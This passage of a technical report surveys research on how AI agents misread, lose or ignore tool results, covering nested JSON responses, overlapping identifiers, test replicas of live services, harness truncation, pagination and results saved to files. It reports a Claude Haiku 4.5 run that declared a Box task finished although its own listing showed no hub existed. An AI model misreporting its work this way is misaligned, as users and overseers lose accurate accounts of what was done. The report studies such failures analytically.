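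|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 91 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | Code | 73 | 64 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct | 95 | 42 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Code | 65 | 50 | 72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Direct | 31 | 0 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Code | 78 | 60 | 89 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were better at finding single values by reading, but better at filtering and combining entries with code. A question such as which rooms cost less than $112.89 requires a comparison for every room. A program does this exactly, while a model reading through the list tends to make mistakes. Code doesn't help the model interpret the field, though. If the prices were in cents, a program that compared them with 112.89 would return the wrong rooms.

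The zero for gpt-oss-120b is probably a poor measure of its ability to read. The model filtered 60% of the lists correctly by writing code, so its direct answers may have failed because of their format or because the experiment capped each output at 1,000 tokens. Kate and colleagues note that their exact-match score penalises extra words. Direct answers did better under a looser score, which accepted any answer that contained the right value. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* found a more extreme effect with numbers in scientific notation, where gpt-oss-20b went from 1.7% correct to 98.8% once the scoring allowed for format. Whether an answer is wrong or only badly formatted matters less for an agent than for a test, because a tool that expects a bare number may reject a correct one with words around it.

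Adding a schema improved the code of 14 of the 15 models, by up to about 12 percentage points. The best result in the study, 83%, came from gpt-oss-120b writing code with a schema. The schema made much less difference to direct answers, which became more accurate for six models and less accurate for nine. A program inferred each schema from the response itself, so the schemas listed the names and types of fields but didn't explain what the fields meant. The improvement in code therefore came from knowing the structure of the response. The study didn't test how much a schema that also stated units and definitions would help.

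In one example, a schema that gave only types described a price field as a string, but every price in the data began with "USD". The schema alone did not indicate the currency, or that a program had to remove those three letters before comparing prices. Models did best when given the full response, and they did better with a shortened response containing one sample of each field than with no response.

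Kate and colleagues examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Most fell into four groups: misreading the structure, confusing fields with similar meanings, ignoring instructions about format, and writing code that crashed. The first three were the most common, although the paper gives no count for each group.

The models that misread the structure often picked the right field from the wrong record. Asked for the area of one type of hotel room, a model gave the area of another. For the flight record with the stop in Helsinki, the model had to say where flight 1406 arrives. The record has one `arrivalAirport` field for the whole journey and one for each leg. The model answered Stockholm, where the journey ends, but the correct answer was Helsinki. The response contained enough to answer correctly, so by this report's criterion it had lost no context. The model lost the context when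 it separated the value from its level in the record.

It is harder to blame the model for confusing similar fields. The hotel room endpoint returned `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, each with a different value. One response listed an "Atura King Room - Free cancellation" next to an "Atura King Room - single occupancy - Free cancellation". A user who asks about the Atura King Room could mean either, and a developer who hadn't seen the documentation would have to guess which of the three fields to search. Kate and colleagues kept this ambiguity because real APIs have it, although it had been removed by hand from earlier test sets.

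Irrelevant fields and records made all of this worse. When the researchers cut each response down to the parts needed for the correct answer, its average length fell from about 61,000 characters to 5,000 and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. They had to know the answer to make these cuts, so the gain is an upper limit on what simplification could achieve. In a separate test, they merged more records into one response, increasing its length from 10,000 tokens to 80,000. GPT-4o lost 7% of its accuracy and Mistral Large lost 91%. The models did better when the record they needed was near the end. Nesting depth had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4, the model they checked for this.

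The makers of these models have since replaced the strongest of them several times. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The closest newer study, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), compared tool calls written as code with tool calls written as JSON across 14 models dating from November 2024 to July 2026. Code did at least as well as JSON for every Anthropic model in the study and for the latest three generations of GPT, but not for three earlier GPT models. In chains of 12 or more dependent calls, code was ahead by 18.8 percentage points. This suggests that writing code has become a safer default, but the study didn't measure whether the models understood what the tools returned.

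*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) asked models to write JSON from source material. Even models whose output fitted the required schema more than 97% of the time got between 17% and 31% of the individual values wrong. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) is about models that put correct values into the wrong records when generating JSON, which is the reverse of the hotel room error. Models that misplace values when they write probably sometimes do so when they read, but neither paper measures that.

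### Identifiers and the systems that issue them

An identifier such as 4471 picks out a record only within the system that issued it. In the historical archive described earlier, document numbers overlapped with scan numbers, and agents gave document numbers when the question called for scan numbers. Identifiers in a live system and a test copy can overlap in the same way. If the live ledger numbers its invoices from 1 to 50,000 and the test copy from 1 to 5,000, every identifier in the test copy also belongs to a live invoice. An agent that finds invoice 4471 in the test copy and sends a request to cancel it to the live ledger will get a confirmation. With long random identifiers, the agent would usually get a "not found" error instead, unless someone made the test copy by duplicating the live database, identifiers included.

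In most office tasks, the agent has to find such identifiers itself. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) has 224 tasks built around working replicas of Slack, the file store Box, the project tracker Linear and Google Calendar. In 147 of the tasks (66%), the request didn't include the identifiers that the agent needed. One task involved two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the root folder, and the agent had to delete the misfiled copy. If a search returned both files without their folders, the agent would have to look up the folders in another call or guess, and a guess would delete the wrong copy half the time.

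Their scoring method is well suited to catching such errors. It compares the service's database before and after the run and lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed. A run passes only if the agent made all the required changes and no others, except to fields such as timestamps. An agent that deleted both copies of the file would fail, even though it had removed the misfiled one.

One run by Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how an uninformative result can lead to a false report. The task was to organise research files into a hub, a type of shared collection in Box. Box had opened hubs to outside software in July 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended, and the agent had no documentation. It listed the folders correctly, then tried to add the files through an older Box feature called Collections, and the service returned null. A null can mean that a value is empty,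 that the field doesn't exist or that the request had no effect, and the result didn't indicate which. The agent then listed the collections and found only "Favorites". It reported that it had finished the task, although no hub existed.

Nothing the agent had read indicated that a hub and a collection are different kinds of object, and the null did not show whether anything had changed. But the list of collections was evidence that the agent had not succeeded, and it disregarded that evidence. When the same model had the Box documentation in its context window, it created the hub, added the files, checked the contents and passed.

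The broader results suggest that documentation helps most when it identifies something new to the model. Across the nine models, it raised scores by 19 points on tasks involving hubs but by only about 3 points on other Box tasks, a gain small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Devstral, the two best models overall, gained about 31 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the other Box tasks. Adding the documentation for all four services to every task did not reliably raise the overall score, and the average on Linear fell by 4 points. The extra pages may have distracted the models from the relevant ones.

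Pysklo and colleagues also looked at what agents did after something went wrong. In eight of the nine models, runs in which the agent looked up the correct value scored higher than runs in which it didn't, and runs in which it repeated the same call scored lower. This doesn't show that looking up the value caused the better scores, because agents may repeat calls only when a task is hard. The labels are also uncertain, since they were assigned by Gemini 3 Flash, one of the nine models tested.

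### When a test copy looks like the real service

The replicas raise a further problem about which system a result describes. Pysklo and colleagues model a service as a function *f* that takes a request *r* and the current state *S*, and returns a new state *S′* and an output *O*. The agent knows only *r* and *O*. They count a replica *f̂* as equivalent to the real service if

*f̂*(*r*, *S*) = *f*(*r*, *S*)

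for every state and for every request that the tasks use. A good replica must therefore return the same output as the real service would. By the criterion used in this report, that is a loss of context whenever the agent may do something in the replica that it must not do in the real service, such as deleting every file to see what happens. The better the replica, the less an agent can learn from its results about where it is.

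An agent may still find clues that it is working with a replica. The replica may respond differently to a request outside the tested set, and invented data can look invented, like the calendar called "Cosmic Voyagers HQ" in one of the tasks. An operator can also tell the agent that it is in a test environment, but this is reliable only if the operator knows where the requests go. In *Agent-Diff*, the harness intercepts all network traffic and sends it to the replicas, so safety doesn't depend on what the agent believes. If someone misconfigured that routing, the agent's requests could reach a real service while its instructions still described a test, and the results might give it no reason to doubt those instructions.

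Even a confident guess may not justify a destructive action. If deleting real files does 1,000 times as much harm as deleting test files does good, an agent has to be more than 99.9% sure that it is in a test copy before deletion is worth the risk. Clues such as an oddly named calendar can't support that much confidence.

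## Results cut short before the model reads them

A tool result that describes the right system and states every unit can still mislead an agent if only part of it reaches the model. Harnesses often truncate long results to a fixed length so that a single result can't fill the context window. The model loses different information depending on where the cut falls.

### Two ways to shorten the same result

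Suppose a billing tool returns eight invoice numbers in 61 characters of JSON:

`{"paid":[4468,4469,4470,4472],"unpaid":[4471,4473,4475,4480]}`

The harness allows 42 characters. The simplest method, a prefix slice, keeps the first 42 and deletes the rest:

`{"paid":[4468,4469,4470,4472],"unpaid":[44`

The text has lost every unpaid invoice but still includes all the paid ones. Its brackets no longer close, so parsing it as JSON will fail. The final 44 is the beginning of 4471, but a model could mistake it for an invoice number.

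A row-aware cut removes whole entries from each list instead:

`{"paid":[4468,4469],"unpaid":[4471,4473]}`

This version has 41 characters, is valid JSON and keeps half of each list. But the tool would return the same text if there were only four invoices, so the model can't tell from it that entries are missing, as it might from the broken version. By the criterion set out earlier, the result has still lost context unless the harness adds a notice about the missing entries.

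A prefix slice also deletes by position. Tools usually write their fields in a fixed order, so the same field goes missing every time, however important it is. If this tool wrote `unpaid` first, the same slice would delete the paid invoices instead.

### A nearly empty window

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found a prefix slice in their own harness. Their agent diagnoses software faults from Linux kernel traces, which record what each running program did. The software runs in containers, isolated packages that typically hold one service each, and the agent has to name the container at fault.

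Over 720 runs, the tools returned 11,189 results. The harness cut 3,827 of them (34%) short, and every shortened result became invalid JSON. It cut them even though the largest prompt in any run filled only 5.75% of the model's 400,000-token window.

Truncation affected one field almost exclusively. Some results contained two lists of containers, and in a sample of 742 calls, one list reached the model 99.3% of the time and the other 4.7%. Faults that started a new process during the trace appeared in the list that usually reached the model, but faults in containers that were already running appeared only in the other. The agent got 40 to 55 out of 60 correct when the fault started a new process, and 0 to 24 out of 60 when the container was already running.

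The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the cut caused the errors. Faults in already running containers may be harder to find even in a full kernel trace, which is how Sehgal and colleagues originally explained the gap. They also added two analysis tools when they repaired the harness, so a later improvement could have come from those tools.

A separate replay of 864 recorded results from 31 runs through both kinds of cut, with no model involved, confirmed the mechanism. The prefix slice broke every result over the limit, and the row-aware cut broke none. The damage was concentrated in tools that return lists, with half of the process listings broken but only 1% of the short summaries.

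The slice affected only 2.5% of calls in this smaller sample, which Sehgal and colleagues give as one reason nobody noticed the defect. That can't be the whole explanation, since the slice affected a third of results in the 720 runs. Their other reasons are more convincing. A nearly empty context window doesn't show that the harness is discarding evidence. Giving a struggling agent a written procedure, the usual remedy, can also hide the problem. When they tried this, the agent reached the same verdict as it had by exploring freely, with 35% of the tokens. A team that saw this improvement might stop looking for a fault in the harness.

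### Other places where a harness loses evidence

Sehgal and colleagues describe an agent's context as the output of a pipeline with five boundaries, one of which is where results are cut short. Their agent splits each investigation among several workers, each with its own subtask and a limited number of tool-calling turns.

| Boundary | What should happen | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Produce to deliver | The harness turns a result into text and passes it to the model. | The harness cut 34% of results. |
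| Deliver to act | A worker acts on what it receives. | Of 554 workers, 51% stopped exactly at their turn limit. |
| Act to retain | The harness keeps the worker's recent history. | In one comparison, raising the limit on history from 80,000 to 150,000 characters raised token use from 303,000 to 545,000. |
| Retain to transfer | The worker hands its findings to the stage that writes the verdict. | Of the same 554 workers, 98 handed over nothing. |
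| Transfer to persist | Findings carry over to the next run. | The team switched this off to keep the runs independent. |

A cut result or a missing hand-off loses evidence that the system already had, while a turn limit stops a worker from collecting evidence. Keeping more history only made the run more expensive. When a worker hands over nothing, the final stage treats that as "nothing found", much as an agent can mistake a failed search for evidence that nothing exists.

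The team proposes that developers count what gets through each boundary and publish the count beside the agent's accuracy. For delivery, developers would count the top-level fields whose content appears in the text the model receives. The team's summary measure is yield, the number of findings an agent records divided by the number of computations it runs.

### More work for the same answer

To test whether the cut changes answers, Sehgal and colleagues put the defects back into the repaired harness one at a time, keeping the agent, model, tools and task the same. The published comparison covers faults that started a new process. It uses five recordings, each run three times per configuration, except for the last configuration, which has ten runs. The figures after the number of correct answers are medians per run.

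| Configuration | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Yield | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, with row-aware cut | 14/15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| Prefix slice | 15/15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | 5% more |
| Prefix slice, field order reversed | 15/15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | 14% more |
| Field order reversed, no cut | 10/10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | 12% fewer |

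The slice destroyed about 40% of the results in a typical run and had no visible effect on the answers. It did lead the agent to make more tool calls, 28% more in the normal field order and 43% more in the reversed order. The number of findings stayed at 11, so the fall in yield (findings per computation) from 11/18 to 11/32 and 11/36 reflects only the extra computations and isn't separate evidence of harm. Although computations roughly doubled, input tokens rose by at most 14%.

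Before the runs, the team predicted that reversing the order would move the culprit's list from the part the slice keeps to the part it deletes, and that accuracy would fall. The slice did delete the culprit from every listing, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. The culprit was the busiest process in the trace, with 14.0% of all kernel events, so it appeared in the top rows of every sorted table the agent built, and a prefix slice keeps those rows.

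Sehgal and colleagues concluded that a cut first makes the agent do extra work, and causes errors only when the agent has no other route to the answer. Suppose a field reaches the agent 5% of the time. An agent that depends on that field alone misses the answer 95% of the time. If the agent also has an independent route that works 90% of the time, it misses the answer only when both fail, which is 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5% of the time.

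They arrived at this rule after their prediction failed, so it needs a separate test in which the culprit doesn't stand out. They had such a case in a trace from a real deployment of 21 containers. The faulty service was one of five Java containers that each produced about 1.4% of kernel events. The tool's listing was 33,370 characters, 5.6 times the harness's limit of 6,000. The slice included 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, where the evidence was.

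Three early attempts to measure the effect on accuracy failed because even the repaired agent couldn't find the culprit. After the team improved delivery again and gave the workers more turns, the repaired agent was right in 3 of 6 runs and the agent with the prefix slice in 0 of 5. This fits the rule but could plausibly be due to chance. If the cut made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the repaired group about 12% of the time. All the runs also used the same trace, so they tested only one fault. The repaired agent's three failures had nothing to do with lost data.

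The replay is also an easy test of row-aware cutting, because every result in the repaired runs fitted on its first page and the agent never had to work from a fraction of the rows. A row-aware cut to 6,000 characters would keep at most 18% of that listing, and might cut the culprit, depending on how it chose the rows.

The effect on accuracy therefore remains unresolved, as Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence comes from one harness, one model and one kind of task, and the results depend on how answers are scored. One configuration scored 14 out of 15 under their original method, which counted any passing mention of the culprit as correct, but only 2 out of 15 when the agent had to commit to an answer. They plan an experiment that changes only the method of delivery and uses an inconspicuous culprit that the repaired agent can reliably find.

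### Limits in other harnesses

The same team read the code of seven packages for building agents and found two that cut output from any tool, both by position. langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three packages don't cut tool output at all, so the context window is the only limit. One cuts only its own tracing data, and one has a shell tool that cuts whole lines and includes a notice that it has done so. The seven include two packages from LangChain and two from AutoGen, so the survey covers fewer than seven independent designs.

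Length limits vary widely. A harness built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) truncates results at 24,000 characters. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks, sets the limit at 100,000. It would deliver the 33,370-character listing whole, while the truncation in langchain-core would keep 1.5% of it.

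In *The Tool Decathlon*, between about 15% and 35% of runs, depending on the model, included an overlong result, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. The agents had tools for searching and paging through the full output, and many got stuck trying to process it, so lost text may not explain the lower success rate. The tasks in those runs may also have been harder, although *The Tool Decathlon* describes many of them as logically simple, such as comparing prices.

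Ordinary logs often can't show whether truncation mattered, because they record only the text the harness delivered, not the text it deleted. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports a comparison of 100,000-byte and 30,000-byte limits on 12 coding tasks. The experimenters found no difference in cost and initially took this as evidence that truncation didn't matter. However, their logs kept only 2,000-character previews of the results, so nobody can now tell whether any result was long enough to reach either limit, and the revised paper calls the test inconclusive. Sehgal and colleagues could replay their results only because their transcripts stored both the full output and the delivered text.

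### Agents that don't ask for the rest

Truncation would matter less if agents requested the missing parts. Many tools support this through pagination, which returns a long result in parts and requires a separate request for each. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined the logs of a public program that connects coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, to services such as code hosts and project trackers. The agents never requested the second part of a truncated response, although long results were common. For one type of request to a project tracker, 37% of the responses exceeded a budget of 8,000 tokens.

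The paper doesn't report how many chances agents had to request the second part, so a count of zero is hard to interpret. If agents made no requests in *n* independent cases, the true request rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 cases and 0.3% for 1,000.

It is also unclear how widely the finding applies. Petrova and colleagues write in their main text that it does "not carry over" to two other teams whose data they obtained, but in their appendix they write only that nobody has verified it outside their own program. The appendix is probably more accurate, because the other teams supplied summary statistics about file searches, which may not have shown whether agents asked for more.

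Other experiments suggest that agents sometimes ask for what is missing, but not reliably. In the experiment described earlier, where a count showed that a second record matched, *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* found that 36 older agents opened that record in 855 of 2,880 runs (30%). Failing to notice the count doesn't explain all of the other runs. When asked how many records matched, Qwen3 Coder Next gave the correct answer, two, 99% of the time. But it didn't open the second record in any of its 80 runs, and it acted anyway in 76 of them.

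Fan and colleagues used a harness that replaced old tool results with short placeholders and gave the agent a tool for retrieving them. Their agents also tended not to retrieve the originals, and in more than half of the settings they never used the tool. Adding the tool improved the success rate in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in three. The study covered three sizes of one open model and one model from another family, so stronger agents may behave differently.

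### Why putting the needed item first didn't help

If agents read only the first part of a result, one remedy is to put the most useful items first. Petrova and colleagues tested this on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. For each bug, a keyword search produced a list of up to 50 files that might need changing. By default, the list followed folder order on disk, which put the right file first in 24.2% of tasks. Ranking the files by how many words their paths shared with the bug report raised this to 35.0%.

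Five language models then received lists in both orders and had to name the right file in 100 tasks, all chosen because the list included it. Ranking put the right file first in about 70% of the tasks, up from 50%, but each model's accuracy rose or fell by less than three percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

The models could already find the file wherever it appeared. Among tasks where the search had found the right file at all, the default order already placed it in the top ten 86% of the time, and even the smallest budget had room for ten paths. Ranking therefore mostly rearranged files that the model was going to see anyway. The probability of a correct answer is

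P(correct) = P(included) × P(correct | included),

and ranking had little effect on either term. The bigger problem was inclusion. The search missed the right file in 221 of the 500 tasks (44.2%), so P(included) was 55.8%. Even a model that identified the file 94% of the time when it was on the list would be right in only about 52% of all tasks.

The experiment may understate the value of good ordering, because the prompt told the models to ignore the list's order. It also told them to treat shared keywords as the strongest clue, so they were already doing what the ranker does. A list of 50 file paths is also easy to read in full, whereas position did affect accuracy in the much longer responses that Kate and colleagues tested.

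Ranking should be more useful when the harness has to drop items, because the order then determines which ones the model sees. In the kernel traces, the busiest process remained after truncation because the agent itself had sorted it to the top.

### One page taken for the whole catalogue

An agent can also request only part of a result and forget that it did so. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes an agent that had to find all the products in an online shop that met certain criteria and save them to a file. It fetched the first 100 products, found that none qualified and concluded that no product in the shop did. The shop had more than 200 products, and some on later pages qualified.

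The first page did provide some evidence. If three of 200 products qualify and the order is random, all three will be missing from the first 100 only 12% of the time. But shops rarely list products at random. If the list runs from newest to oldest and the criteria favour old stock, the first page may contain no matches even when the full list has dozens.

This is one example, but the benchmark's overall results are consistent with it. The researchers kept the task the same while giving agents more information to deal with. When that information grew from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's average number of tool calls fell from 48 to 42 and its success rate fell from 39% to 21%. Most of the other models also stopped exploring more as the information grew. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more thorough.

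Zeng and colleagues let models call tools from a program, which at 128,000 tokens raised the success rate of GPT-5.2 from 39% to 49% and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 11% to 24%. In one run, the model wrote a loop that requested products 100 at a time until it received a page with fewer than 100. A model reading page after page can lose track of whether it has finished, but the loop checks after every page. It's unclear how much of the gain came from handling pagination this way, because the programs also kept long results out of the context window.

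Such a loop can still fail without warning. If the server silently limits every page to 50 products, the first page will contain fewer than the 100 requested, and the program will treat it as the last one. Some tools offer no way to continue. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* found 36 lookup tools that limited their results but neither indicated that more matches might exist nor provided a way to get them. Seven of these returned only the first match.

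### What agents do after a truncation notice

When a harness adds a notice that a result was cut, agents usually respond to it. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 published runs by coding agents, covering two open-weight models in two harnesses. Truncation notices appeared in only 518 of 56,164 tool results (0.92%), because most results were short, with medians of 118 to 286 tokens depending on the model and harness. But a run contained about 94 results on average, so most runs (367 of 600, or 61%) included at least one notice.

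In 468 cases, the notice included advice on how to get the missing material, such as searching the output for a particular term. The agent's next action was a narrower request in 76.9% of these cases, compared with 44.0% of the 50 cases where the notice included no advice. No agent simply repeated the command that had produced the truncated result.

Petrova and colleagues did not look for this kind of recovery. They counted only explicit requests for the next part, so they would have counted an agent that ran a more specific search as not paginating. A narrower search may even be better when the agent knows what it needs, because the agent avoids reading pages of irrelevant text. It is less suitable for the shop task, where the agent has to check every product.

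The difference between 76.9% and 44.0% suggests that advice helps, but nobody assigned the notices at random. The two kinds of notice may have come from different harnesses or followed different commands. The data also exclude runs that reached their turn limit or ended early, so they leave out agents that got stuck on a long result. Kumar and Pandey also didn't check whether the narrower requests recovered what the cut had removed.

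The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) adjusts the advice in its notices to the tools the agent has. The notices suggest delegating the reading if the agent can start a helper agent, and searching the output in sections if it can't. Without this adjustment, helper agents tried to start helpers of their own and failed. *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, bans silent truncation and includes the page number and the total number of pages in every response. Other harnesses avoid truncation by saving long results to files, as *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* notes, but the agent then has to open the file.

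## Results saved to files that the agent may not open

The coding tool Cursor saves long output from shell commands and MCP tools to files so that all of it stays available without filling the context window, as Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery*. The agent reads the end of the file first, then more if necessary. That works well for a log whose last lines contain an error message, but the last lines of an invoice list may be no more relevant than any others.

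Other harnesses give the model a preview of the file, an index of its sections or a tool for searching it. TrueFoundry, whose harness supplies a preview and the file's location, points out that agents can't always request a smaller result. For example, a request for a single proposed code change can return a very long description.

Saving results to files can also cut costs. A harness normally sends the model its whole history on every turn, so a pasted result of 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, adds about 250,000 input tokens over ten turns. A saved result adds only the lines the agent reads, though the agent needs extra turns to read them. Katz reports that saving results to files reduced how often Cursor had to summarise its agent's history, but gives no figures on accuracy.

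Saving tool results to files could reduce accuracy because a saved result enters the context window only if the agent opens the file, whereas a pasted result is already there.

### One pH value in two files

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* examines this choice using PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and dissolved substances. To answer a question, the agent writes an input file, runs the simulation and looks up a quantity such as the pH. PHREEQC writes a full report that can exceed 800,000 characters. The agent can also have it write chosen quantities to a separate file, where they appear with more digits.

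The team re-ran the simulations behind 200 multiple-choice questions and kept the 158 whose official answer they could confirm. They then varied how the report reached the agent.

| Delivery | What the agent received after a simulation |
|---|---|
| Pasted | The report, with the middle removed if it exceeded 100,000 characters |
| Index | A list of the report's sections and the line where each one starts |
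| Keyword search | The report's length, and a tool for searching it |
| Pasted if it fits | The report if it had no more than 100,000 characters, otherwise the index |
| Index, report named | The index, and an instruction to answer from the report |
| Index, rounding rule | The index, and an instruction to round correctly |

Question 121 asks for the pH of water after a first addition of sulphuric acid. The options were 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. In one run with the index, GPT-5.1 took these steps:

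1. It wrote an input file that also told PHREEQC to save the pH to a separate file.
2. It ran the simulation and received an index with 19 entries, which included the section containing the pH.
3. It opened its own file, which gave the pH as 2.75065.
4. It answered 2.750.

The correct answer, 2.751, was on line 120 of the report that GPT-5.1 never opened. The agent could also have got it by rounding the 2.75065 in its own file, but it cut off the last two digits instead. When the harness pasted in the report, the agent answered correctly. The report was only 6,957 bytes, so moving it to a file had saved little space in the context window.

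The paper calls this behaviour evidence substitution, which means the agent leaves the tool's main report unopened and answers from an output it defined itself. With the index, GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 created its own files just as often when it was given the report directly, but it read them in only 30% of those runs, compared with 87% of runs with the index.

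### Computing, seeing and using the right value

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent ran the wrong simulation, never saw the right value, or saw it and still chose the wrong option. PHREEQC gives the same output whenever it runs the same input, so the team re-ran all 11,007 simulations from the agents' logs and compared the output with what each agent had read. For questions with numeric answers, they measured three rates:

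- **Build (*p*)** is the share of runs in which the agent's simulations produced the correct value.
- **Exposure (*s*)** is the share of those runs in which the value reached the agent, from either file.
- **Closure (*c*)** is the share of runs with exposure in which the agent chose the correct option.

Multiplying the three gives the share of runs in which the agent computed the correct value, saw it and answered with it. For GPT-5.2 with the index, this is

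0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824 = 0.467,

and when an instruction also named the report as authoritative, it is

0.631 × 0.954 × 0.988 = 0.595.

The same rates, applied to 1,000 runs, show where the right answers went.

| GPT-5.2, per 1,000 runs | Pasted | Index | Index, report named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed the correct value | 650 | 625 | 631 |
| Also saw it | 628 | 567 | 602 |
| Also answered with it | 598 | 467 | 595 |

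GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about equally often in all three cases. With the index alone, it did not see the value in 58 runs and saw it but answered wrongly in another 100. Naming the report reduced these counts to 29 and 7.

Neither product equals total accuracy, which was 58.0% with the index and 66.8% with the report named. Agents sometimes chose the right option without seeing the correct value, by guessing or picking the option nearest to a wrong result. The products also cover only the 137 numeric questions, while total accuracy includes 21 others that ask for a name, a count or a comparison.

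The audit can mislabel a run if the correct number appears in the output as the value of another quantity. Its labels agreed with a human reading in 52 of 58 runs, and the main pattern also held for the 93 questions whose correct value appears only once in the reference report.

Truncation caused many of the closure failures. In 35 of its runs with the index, GPT-5.2 saw a number that rounds to the correct option but truncates to a wrong one, and it chose the wrong one 26 times. GPT-5.1 did so in 19 of 27 such runs and Sonnet in 1 of 35. The GPT models chose the truncated option 72% of the time when it matched the first digits of the number exactly, but 39% when the option and the number were in different notations. This suggests they were matching digits rather than rounding.

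The exposure failures had a different cause. An agent's own file contains only the quantities the agent asked for. Sometimes the agent had asked for the wrong quantity, such as a logarithm related to a substance's concentration, and answered from that. An agent handling invoices could make the same mistake if it exported only the identifiers and amounts, then read the export instead of the full statement, which gives the currency.

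In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, an earlier paper from largely the same team, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) also found that the index hurt GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which they blamed on the models' limited ability to navigate the report. The audit doesn't support that explanation. Of the 30 losses under the index or keyword search that the team read by hand, only one involved opening the wrong section. The savings in input tokens also look smaller in the later study, at about 6% to 13% for the three GPT models, compared with 11% to 57% for the stronger models in the earlier paper. Extra turns probably used up part of the saving, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 took about nine steps with the index and seven without it.

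### The same simulation delivered two ways

In the full runs, agents with the index wrote different simulations from agents with the pasted report, so the simulations could have caused some of the difference in accuracy. To rule this out, the team stopped each of GPT-5.2's runs with pasted reports at its first successful simulation, then continued it three times with the report pasted in and three times with the index. In these continuations, the agent could read files and submit an answer but couldn't run another simulation.

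Across 131 numeric questions, accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the index, a loss of 9.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). The loss was 10.1 points for the 115 reports short enough to paste in whole, so report length doesn't explain it. On the 84 questions where the report definitely contained the correct value, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.7%.

This replay also gave both groups the same prompt. In the full runs, the prompt for the pasted report discouraged agents from opening further files, while the prompt for the index told them to read files, so the difference in prompts may have affected what the agents read. But the team replayed only GPT-5.2, so the evidence that delivery alone causes the loss comes from one model.

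### Naming the right file

If the agents were just bad at rounding, a reminder of the rule should have helped. The team compared an instruction to round to the nearest value and not truncate with an instruction to treat the report as authoritative and not answer from their own files. The table also includes a new run with the plain index as a control. All figures are percentages.

| Delivery | GPT-5.2 report unopened | GPT-5.2 closure | GPT-5.2 accuracy | GPT-5.1 report unopened | GPT-5.1 closure | GPT-5.1 accuracy |
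|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index (control) | 57.0 | 83.5 | 63.3 | 48.7 | 89.3 | 53.8 |
| Index, rounding rule | 55.1 | 81.5 | 59.5 | 45.9 | 81.8 | 56.6 |
| Index, report named | 0.0 | 98.8 | 66.8 | 1.6 | 99.2 | 61.7 |
| Pasted if it fits | 5.3 | 94.9 | 67.9 | 1.1 | 98.5 | 61.8 |
| Pasted | 0.0 | 95.3 | 67.7 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 65.8 |

The rounding rule didn't help. GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated option in 17 of 25 cases, and GPT-5.1 in 14 of 19. Naming the report worked because the report already gave each value with the right number of digits, so the agents had nothing to round. Pasting in the reports that fit worked about as well, and a harness can do that without having to identify the authoritative file.

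The size of the gain is less certain. GPT-5.2 gained 3.5 points over the control run but 7.9 over the average of all five index runs, because the control run happened to score well. GPT-5.1 gained on both comparisons but was still about five points less accurate than with pasted reports, though that gap could be due to chance. Truncation accounts for only about a fifth of GPT-5.1's original loss. With the index, it also declined to choose any option in 6.1% of runs, compared with 1.9% with the pasted report.

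The two instructions also differed in more than one way. The successful one named the right file and warned that the agents' own files contain "unrounded values that can match a neighboring option". The team tried only one wording of each instruction. Pasting in short reports is a useful comparison because it added no instruction and still removed most of the problem.

### Models without a net loss

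When they used the index, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored within one point of their accuracy with the report pasted in. Sonnet also read its own files in 63% of runs, but it usually opened the report as well. In 33 runs it saw both the report's value and a longer number that truncates to a wrong option, and it answered correctly in 32 of them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 together answered correctly in only 3 of 12 such runs, so opening the report may not be enough if the agent also reads its own file.

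GPT-5.4's overall score changed little because two opposite effects largely cancelled out. It did not open the report in 42% of runs and was misled by truncation in 15 of 31 cases, but its simulations produced the correct value more often with the index (80.0%) than with the pasted report (73.7%). When told to answer from the report, it kept most of that advantage and scored 81.6%, about eight points above its average under either of the other two methods. A developer comparing only the overall scores would have concluded that the index did no harm.

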